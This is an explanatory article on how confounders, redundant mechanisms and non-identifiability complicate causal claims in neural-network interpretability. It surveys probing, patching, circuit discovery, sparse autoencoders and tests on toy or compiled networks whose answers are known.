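# Confounders in Interpretability Research: Large Networks and Simple Systems

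## What a confounder is in a trained network

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Nobody writes that procedure in advance. Developers start a language model with random parameters (the numbers that describe the connections inside the network), feed it a vast amount of text, and let an algorithm adjust the parameters trillions of times to make the correct next word more likely. Afterwards they can read every parameter and intermediate number. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron, but still no explanation of how it works.

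Researchers experiment by picking a suspected cause inside the network and checking whether the behaviour goes with it. A confounder is something that varies with the suspected cause and could itself produce the observed effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The model may represent the request as toxic, or it may react to a superficial feature that accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Ordinary data may not separate these explanations, but the difference matters because a model that tracks toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests.

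### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head calculates a weight for each position it can draw on, and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current list. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately, using a bank of simple units, the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the full equations, which in outline come to

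$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell}$ and $m_{\ell}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP. Every part adds its output to a running total, from which later parts read. At the end, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training stops.

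### Tools for reading and changing activations

The parts of the network add their outputs together, so an experimenter can read, delete or replace one part's output while the rest runs as usual.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, and the weights together define a direction. Networks often represent properties of the input, called features, as such directions. High accuracy means that information about the feature is available at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing.

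Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average over many inputs, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the matching activation from another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates patching with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The experimenter stores a component's activation from the Italian prompt, inserts it while the model processes the French one, and measures how far the scores shift from "Paris" towards "Rome". A large shift means that the component carries something that distinguishes the prompts. The experiment cannot detect what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Because the comparison prompt determines what the experiment can detect, researchers like to use minimal pairs, which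 are two inputs that differ only in the property under study.

Researchers use many such measurements to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they credit with one behaviour. They test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it, and whether it is sufficient by keeping it and replacing everything outside it with activations from a different input. Faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues put typical faithfulness at 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, so even with a good circuit, other mechanisms could explain the rest.

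A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, helps when researchers have no list of concepts to look for. It is a small additional network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training penalises both errors in the rewritten activations and the use of too many directions at once. People or language models then name each direction from the texts on which it is most active. The choice of texts can mislead them. In an experiment that Sharkey and colleagues recount, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an early language model from Google, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

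### A worked example: film reviews

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of a film review. The researcher collects 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, but 90% of the positive reviews are of comedies and 90% of the negative ones are of dramas. The researcher then trains a probe to detect sentiment, but it learns a direction that tracks only genre, so it labels every comedy positive and every drama negative.

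| Invented reviews | Original set | Balanced set | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive comedies | 450 | 250 | right |
| Positive dramas | 50 | 250 | wrong |
| Negative dramas | 450 | 250 | right |
| Negative comedies | 50 | 250 | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | |

The probe scores 90% on the original set but only 50%, which is chance, on reviews where every combination of genre and sentiment is equally common. Collecting another million reviews from the original source would not expose the fault, because the new reviews would carry the same imbalance. A random baseline, which is the same analysis run on a network or method whose relevant parts are random, would not expose it either. If the researcher shuffled the sentiment labels and trained the probe again, accuracy on fresh reviews would drop to about 50%. The original 90% would then look like a real finding about sentiment, but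 the probe is detecting genre.

The original data already contained evidence against the probe, which misclassifies all 100 reviews that break the correlation between genre and sentiment. If there had been no such reviews, nobody could have separated the two concepts without further assumptions. The 50% result does not show that the model lacks a representation of sentiment. The model may represent both properties, and the probe may have picked up the wrong one. Training a new probe on balanced reviews would test this.

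*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews, in which genre predicted sentiment. To test them, people edited reviews to reverse the sentiment while leaving most of the text alone. One neural classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original reviews to 55.7% on the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell less. Training the first classifier on both versions raised its accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions. The classifiers worked directly from text, so the confounder was in the trained system itself, whereas with a probe it can be in either the model or the probe.

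Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, created the imbalance on purpose. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known sentiment, subject domain, tense and voice, then over-sampled certain combinations, such as positive sentences about science. Probes on two small language models identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation between a pair reached 0.5, and got worse beyond that. Genre and sentiment in the invented reviews correlate at 0.8, well above that level. The team also tried steering, which means pushing activations along a direction to change the output. Raising one concept with an SAE direction often changed several others, even when each direction had seemed specific to one concept. Template-like sentences are much narrower than ordinary text, so the 0.5 threshold can't be assumed to hold in general.

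*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) examined how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from such companions, using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", the team trained a normal probe and collected images that it wrongly flagged as containing the concept. They then trained a decoy probe with those images as its positive examples. On real images, half with the concept and half without, the decoy probes averaged 74% accuracy and the normal probes 81%. However, the decoy images had all scored high on the normal probe, so some of the agreement between the probes follows from how the team selected the images, and the seven-point gap does not measure the share of accuracy that comes from background scenery. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without a single example of its concept in the training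 data.

Whether genre is a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who only needs to sort more reviews from the same site could use the genre probe and be right nine times in ten. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone building a scientific theory has to choose what to explain and what to treat as a confounder, and that AI researchers often make this choice without noticing. For example, a team that averages its results over several training runs with different random starts is treating the differences between runs as noise.

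### Where the entanglement comes from

Large language models give confounders several ways in.

- Properties of text correlate with one another. Topic goes with vocabulary and word frequency with part of speech, so a direction that tracks one will partly track the other.
- One component can have several roles, as researchers have found for both neurons and attention heads. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.
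- Several components can do the same job. Where each would be enough on its own to produce the behaviour, the behaviour is overdetermined.
- Mechanisms can form together in training. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, appeared alongside a rise in models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

Ablation can miss real causes when a behaviour is overdetermined. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the answer. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will score both at zero, even though removing both would destroy the behaviour. Self-repair can make causes even harder to find. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which switching off one part of a model caused other parts to change what they did and take over its function.

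Neurons with shared roles cause the opposite mistake. If a neuron contributes to grammar in general, deleting it will make the network worse at classifying film reviews, along with everything else, and an experimenter who measured only the reviews might call it a sentiment neuron. Such neurons are common, but Barez and colleagues caution against inferring superposition from them, since neurons can mix concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

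Researchers have also been misled by features left over from early training. Neurons that respond to a single output class once looked like a promising way to understand image networks, because each seemed to have one clear meaning. Biderman and colleagues recount how later experiments found that these neurons damaged performance, and how further work identified them as a remnant of early training. The neurons were present in networks that worked well, but were not the reason the networks worked. Following a model through training can expose such mistakes, though the overall error curve is a poor guide because it can fall smoothly while separate skills appear abruptly.

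### Small systems with known answers

One response is to study something simpler. In 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues popularised the training method that most networks still use, they could inspect each weight and activation of a small network and label the rule it encoded. A modern toy model, a small network or artificial dataset built to isolate one phenomenon, recovers some of that advantage. The researcher defines the task exactly and generates the data, so sentiment does not vary with an unrecorded genre. In some cases the researcher also builds in a ground truth, a mechanism or set of features known in advance. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers who compile a short program into a network's weights and then check whether an interpretability tool recovers it, which lets them see any step the tool misses.

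Planting a known rule in a model does not remove every confounder. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), AI agents try to recover a planted rule that language models use to answer yes or no. The agents did better on models that had kept more of their general ability, but this does not establish that capable models are easier to interpret. One agent showed the same pattern even though it saw only ten inputs with their correct answers and never otherwise interacted with the model, so the model's ability could not have helped it.

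The confounder was the difficulty of the rule. Simple rules are easier to guess, and installing them does less damage to the model's other abilities. The rules were decision trees with one to four levels of questions, with twenty models per level. Sorting them by number of levels would not have removed the problem, because for half of the two-level trees a single field of the input was enough to reproduce every answer in the sample. The experimenters found the confounder because they knew the rules and could measure how hard each one actually was, but no such list of rules exists for a commercial chatbot.

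An experiment on a simple system rules out more explanations than the same experiment on a large model, though even a complete record of the simple system's behaviour may fit more than one mechanism. But the conclusions are about the simple system, and people want to understand large models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks. Sharkey and colleagues also worry about incentives, because a field that tests its tools on small models and hand-picked subtasks may end up with tools that work only there. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that the field lacks a mathematical theory of learning that would specify when the assumptions behind interpretability methods hold. Without such a theory, researchers have to test separately whether each finding transfers from small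 models to large ones.

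## When evidence can single out one mechanism

Researchers can record every activation in a small network and try almost any intervention, but several mechanisms may still fit everything they record. Whether only one fits depends on the question, the experiments, and what researchers accept as an explanation. Statisticians and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and interpretability researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

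### Three levels of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about which things go together in data collected without any intervention. Intervention is about what happens, on average, when an experimenter changes something. A counterfactual is about how one case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer questions at a higher one.

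*Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to a model that refuses some requests. At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused them and trains a probe to predict refusal from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain information about refusal, but as with any probe, the model may not use that information. Some other concept represented in an earlier layer might confound the result by affecting both these activations and the refusal.

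At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the layer's activations $h$ with chosen values $\tilde{h}$ and compares the new refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h = \tilde{h}))$, with the ordinary rate $p(y)$. The "do" means that the researcher set the value. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. It does not show that refusal depends only on this layer, or that the same change would work against new jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a model's safety training.

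A counterfactual question can be about one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded: what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer holds for that run, but extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the network interact.

Researchers disagree about how hard counterfactuals are to obtain. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions of the observed run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues point out that activation patching carries out only the second step, and they consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable at present. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, however, Mueller (2024) describes counterfactuals in neural networks as easy to obtain, because researchers control the whole computation.

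The two positions are compatible if they concern different questions. Without random sampling, a network's output depends only on its parameters and the prompt, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows exactly how that change affects the output. It is harder to determine whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the experimenter first has to decide which activations amount to recognising harm and which others to hold fixed.

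Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods support. This result depends on how the team classified verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without intending a causal claim.

### Estimands and identifiability

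An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it were known exactly. A probe's estimand is how well a classifier can read a concept from the activations. Determining whether the model uses the concept requires a different estimand, the change in output when an experimenter alters the concept's representation.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses that fit the evidence give it the same value. For a statistical model with parameters $\theta$, the corresponding condition is

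$\theta \neq \theta' \Rightarrow P_{\theta} \neq P_{\theta'}$

meaning that different parameters always produce different distributions of data. If two settings of the parameters produce the same distribution, no amount of data will decide between them.

Whether two things can be told apart depends on the experiments people can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

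For the same reason, nobody can separate sentiment from topic if they always change together. Let sentiment $s$ and topic $t$ each be 1 or −1, and suppose that $s = t$ in every available text. Then $s$, $t$ and their average $(s+t)/2$ are equal on every text, so a probe that matches one matches all three. A text with $s = 1$ and $t = -1$ distinguishes them, because the three scores are then 1, −1 and 0. Steering does not separate them if it also changes the sentiment and topic of the model's outputs together.

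Some methods come with a proof of what they can recover. Sparse shift autoencoders, a variant of the SAE, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, training recovers each concept that varies, up to order and scale. But if every pair that changes sentiment also changes topic, the method will not recover either one separately. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee, because quite different sets of directions can score about equally well on reconstruction and sparsity.

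### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects comparable results from interpretability, including plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, and distinguishes four failures:

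- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, dataset or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between estimand and claim: the researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes the concept.

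Ordinary statistical methods address estimation error, and well-chosen random baselines catch many mismatches. Neither removes non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

To make the terms precise, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. The researcher chooses a distribution $\mu$ over questions $q$, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error $D$. For a finite list of questions, the expected error of an explanation is

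$L(e) = \sum_{q} \mu(q)\, D\big(N(q),\, e(q)\big)$

where $N(q)$ is the network's actual answer to a question and $e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts. If even the lowest achievable error is high, the explanations are misspecified. If several explanations share the lowest error, and differ in more than ways the researcher has agreed to ignore, the task is not identifiable.

The two main sources of non-identifiability are underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, the data are too weak to distinguish between predictive models, as when many different probes fit the same labels. Researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer explanations, for example by using simpler probes. In overdetermination, the network itself contains redundant mechanisms. Simpler explanations don't help here and may mislead, so researchers need more varied interventions.

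### Two sufficient causes

Take a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is $\max(A, B)$. When $X = 1$, both parts and the output equal 1. Removing $A$ gives $\max(0, 1) = 1$, and removing $B$ also gives 1, but removing both gives 0. Ablating one part at a time would therefore miss the whole mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares three possible circuits for this network (with a logical OR, which gives the same results). Each circuit keeps its own parts and sets everything else to 0. The table shows what each circuit predicts.

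| Experiment | Network's output | $A$ only | $B$ only | $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=1$, set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=1$, set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful as long as nobody intervenes on a single part. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the only one that is right in every row and leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. No general preference for simplicity can break the tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

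Changing one part at a time settles the question if the experimenter compares the result with each circuit's prediction. Setting $A$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, which contradicts the circuit that contains only $A$, even though it looks like a null result. If at least one permitted explanation is exactly right, adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit the results. The experiments to add are obvious in this example, but in a large network a redundant pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance where to look.

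Mueller argues that the usual practice of ablating one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, including components that are only partly redundant. If two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, removing either one barely changes that response, so both effects may fall below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

A related pattern is preemption, in which one cause suppresses another that would otherwise have acted. Self-repair in language models is an example, since backup attention heads contribute little until an experimenter removes the main head. An experimenter using ablation can find the main head on the first pass, but must remove it and search again to find the backups.

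Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active. In the $\max$ network, setting either part to 1 when $X = 0$ raises the output, so this test finds both. It would miss parts that work only in combination. Finding those requires searching over sets of components, which soon takes a lot of computation because 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Varied data can also help. A neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms may have the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries but different effects on other text.

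It is less clear how often causes are hidden this way in language models. Backup heads are well documented, but Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of several components usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect.

### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

Mueller warns that a chain of arrows in a circuit does not guarantee that the first component affects the last. For example, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component in a network may strongly influence a neuron that strongly influences the output, yet have almost no effect on the output itself, because the component also triggers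 something that cancels the effect.

One safe case is a bottleneck, where the middle component lies on every path from the starting component to the final one, and the starting component can make it take any of its values. Individual neurons and heads rarely meet these conditions, because information can flow around them. Mueller therefore suggests reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

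Researchers who keep only the components that change the final output may miss how the model computes its intermediate results. Marks and colleagues published a circuit for how Pythia-70M, a small open language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promoted the next number, but none of that feature's inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit ran from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number lists, to detectors of increasing sequences.

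It also included features for numbers in a particular citation format, probably because the sample contained many such citations. A circuit that kept every local influence would fill up with details like this, but keeping only influences on the output had hidden the steps that explain the number feature.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the field's usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

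The team first enumerated the possible circuits and ran each as a separate network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, the team listed the interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that, when changed, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

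One neuron can be read as several different logic gates because its activation is continuous, and the reading depends on the cut-off used to convert it to a gate's two values. In one example network, a neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. A cut-off of −0.003 makes the neuron a gate that is off only when both inputs are 1, while a cut-off of 0.321 makes it a gate that is on only when both are 0.

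The counts depend on what qualifies as a different explanation. In the same network, two of the successful algorithms use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for a condition or its opposite. Merging such pairs would lower the total but would still leave more than one explanation, because either of two neurons can supply the step that checks whether at least one input is 1.

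Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for known algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, since the team examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Although the networks were small enough for the team to count alternative explanations, none had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm.

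Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that a network with spare capacity has more room for redundant solutions. It also suggests that a toy model trained on one easy task may be unusually ambiguous.

Interventions singled out one circuit in the $\max$ example but left 159 matches here because the algorithm search tested only the neurons in each match. It did not test whether the match also predicted the effect of changing the other neurons.

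Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not check whether the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, but if they do, the full network has at least that many. Language models are far too large for such an exhaustive search, though repeated attempts to extract a circuit from the same model can give different results.

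### What an unrestricted mapping can prove

The search for neurons that match an algorithm applies causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map between its variables and the network's activations. The researcher then uses a form of activation patching to replace only the part of the activations that represents one variable, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers use linear maps because they hypothesize that networks represent features as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

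Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
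- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a perfect map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, this is because each layer's activations determine the input. A complicated enough map can therefore match each input to the value that the algorithm would compute from it, and then to an activation from which the later layers produce the required output. The algorithm that the researcher wanted to find in the network then comes from the map itself.

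The team then trained maps of increasing complexity. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chose a name based on the order of the names. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but the team could still align the algorithm with them using non-linear maps. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

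The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, so it was more informative about what the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, which suggests that they too can learn part of the answer.

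The theorem shows that a misleading map exists, but not that training will find it. In a separate test on small networks, no map scored above about 50% with one of the proposed algorithms. In the sentence task, the non-linear maps worked on new examples with familiar names but failed when all the test names were new. Testing a map on held-out material that differs in kind from its training examples can therefore expose some false matches.

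Sutter and colleagues conclude that a causal test still needs an assumption about how the network stores information. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Otherwise researchers must trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers respond that an explanation does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict and control its behavior.

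In the $\max$ network, someone who believes that $A$ alone produces the output will predict every ordinary output correctly and can switch the output on by setting $A$ to 1. But if the output is harmful and they delete $A$ to prevent it, the output will still occur. A pragmatist could fairly reply that anyone who plans to delete $A$ should test the deletion first. That test is also one of the experiments that ruled out the wrong circuits, so in this case the pragmatic standard and the demand for identifiability require the same test.

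Joshi and colleagues propose that different uses need different amounts of detail. Sorting inputs into two classes would require only a representation that keeps the classes linearly separable, even if it mixes many concepts. Steering would require the directions for one concept to stay separate from those for other concepts, though directions for the same concept can mix. Editing an individual piece of knowledge would require each element to be separate. The team lists finding the weakest sufficient condition for each use as a problem for future research.

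The pragmatic view is weakest when people use an explanation in conditions they have not tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on SAE features that stopped working well when the data changed. They accept that testing under many conditions partly addresses this problem, and they have not yet shown that their own framework can predict such failures.

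*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim, but recommends a random baseline and an estimate of uncertainty even when success is measured by usefulness. It also recommends that researchers who cannot narrow the explanations to one report all those that fit the evidence. Researchers who had not yet intervened on any single part of the $\max$ network would report that either pathway may be sufficient, which would warn someone who planned to remove only $A$.

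## Tests on systems whose answer is known

Researchers who extract a plausible circuit from a large language model have no known correct circuit to compare it with, but they can first test the method on a system whose answer is known. In some tests, they plant a mechanism or a set of features and see whether the method finds it. In others, they run the method on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned the mechanism, and see whether the method returns one anyway.

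### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. Some operations work on each position in the text separately, as an MLP does, while others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

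One of their examples calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to that position:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with one node for each operation.
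2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each node separately, into an MLP or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that every calculation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the network's running total and connects the parts.
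6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled network for this example, the running total has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The network has an attention layer, an MLP, another attention layer and another MLP, but only the middle two do anything. If a tool returns a circuit that includes the first attention layer, the circuit is wrong.

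Ordinary training would not produce weights like these. Most of them are zero, and every variable keeps its own dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that never use it. A tool that read one dimension at a time would do well on a compiled network and could fail on an ordinary one. RASP programs also return a definite answer, whereas a language model's circuits often slightly raise or lower the probabilities of many tokens. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. They add that a good method could also fail on them if it relies on properties that only trained networks have.

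They tried to make the networks more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single compression matrix, penalizing departures from the original layer outputs. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the outputs of its layers no longer closely matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single quantity. Even this restricted training had changed how the network worked, so the program no longer described it exactly.

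### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, use ordinary training but add penalties that force a chosen circuit into the network. They assign each step of a compiled program to a particular attention head or MLP in a new network, and leave some heads unassigned. Training then uses pairs of inputs and penalises three kinds of error:

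- The network gives the wrong output on an ordinary run.
- The experimenters replace one step's value with its value from the other input, in both the program and the network, and the two outputs differ.
- The experimenters make the same kind of replacement in an unassigned part of the network, and the output changes.

An earlier training method lacked the third penalty. Networks trained that way passed the second test, but parts outside the intended circuit still affected their outputs. Gupta and colleagues used the penalty and trained their main networks until they passed both replacement tests on every validation example. Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 contain compiled programs and one contains a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had described in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

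The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks, but the known answer is still incomplete. Replacing an unassigned part's activations with their average hardly ever changed the output, but setting them to zero sometimes did. In one network, zeroing an unassigned attention head changed 42% of the outputs. The penalty allows unassigned parts to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes but averaging preserves. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally enters, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate.

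They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits automatically. Each method scores the network's connections, and a good one ranks those inside the planted circuit above the rest. Several use gradients to estimate how a tiny change in each activation would affect the output.

| Method | How it works | Result against ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) | Works back from the output, testing connections by patching and dropping those with little effect | – |
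| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates all the effects from gradients, averaged over several points | No significant difference |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | Significantly worse |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Trains a mask that switches whole components off | Significantly worse |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates all the effects from gradients at one point | Significantly worse |

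The comparison between ACDC and subnetwork probing on components gave a p-value of about 0.0004, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. On one network, however, three of the other four methods beat ACDC.

An earlier evaluation had found these two methods about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be unreliable as a reference. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the hand-made circuit in GPT-2 small affected the output more than some inside it, so a method could score lower for finding a real cause.

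The planting procedure may have influenced the new ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every replacement test. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they work on ordinary networks. This cannot fully explain the ranking, because one gradient-based method did as well as ACDC.

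Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The small gradients weaken that argument, since a method could fail here because of how the circuit got into the network. Success shows that a method can find one algorithm in a very small network that does nothing else, whereas a language model runs many algorithms at once.

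### Planting features for sparse autoencoders

Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because their networks have too few features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dispensed with the network and generated artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation is

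$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$

where $f_i$ is a feature's direction, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features are active at once. In one version of the data, every feature is equally common. In the other, frequencies range from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features that researchers find in real models.

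The team trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct average number of active ones. They differ in how they limit the active directions:

- TopK keeps the 20 strongest for every input.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more than another.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction.
- Matryoshka arranges its directions in nested sets.

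Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance,

$1 - \dfrac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Because the true features were known, Korznikov and colleagues could also check how closely the nearest SAE direction matched each one.

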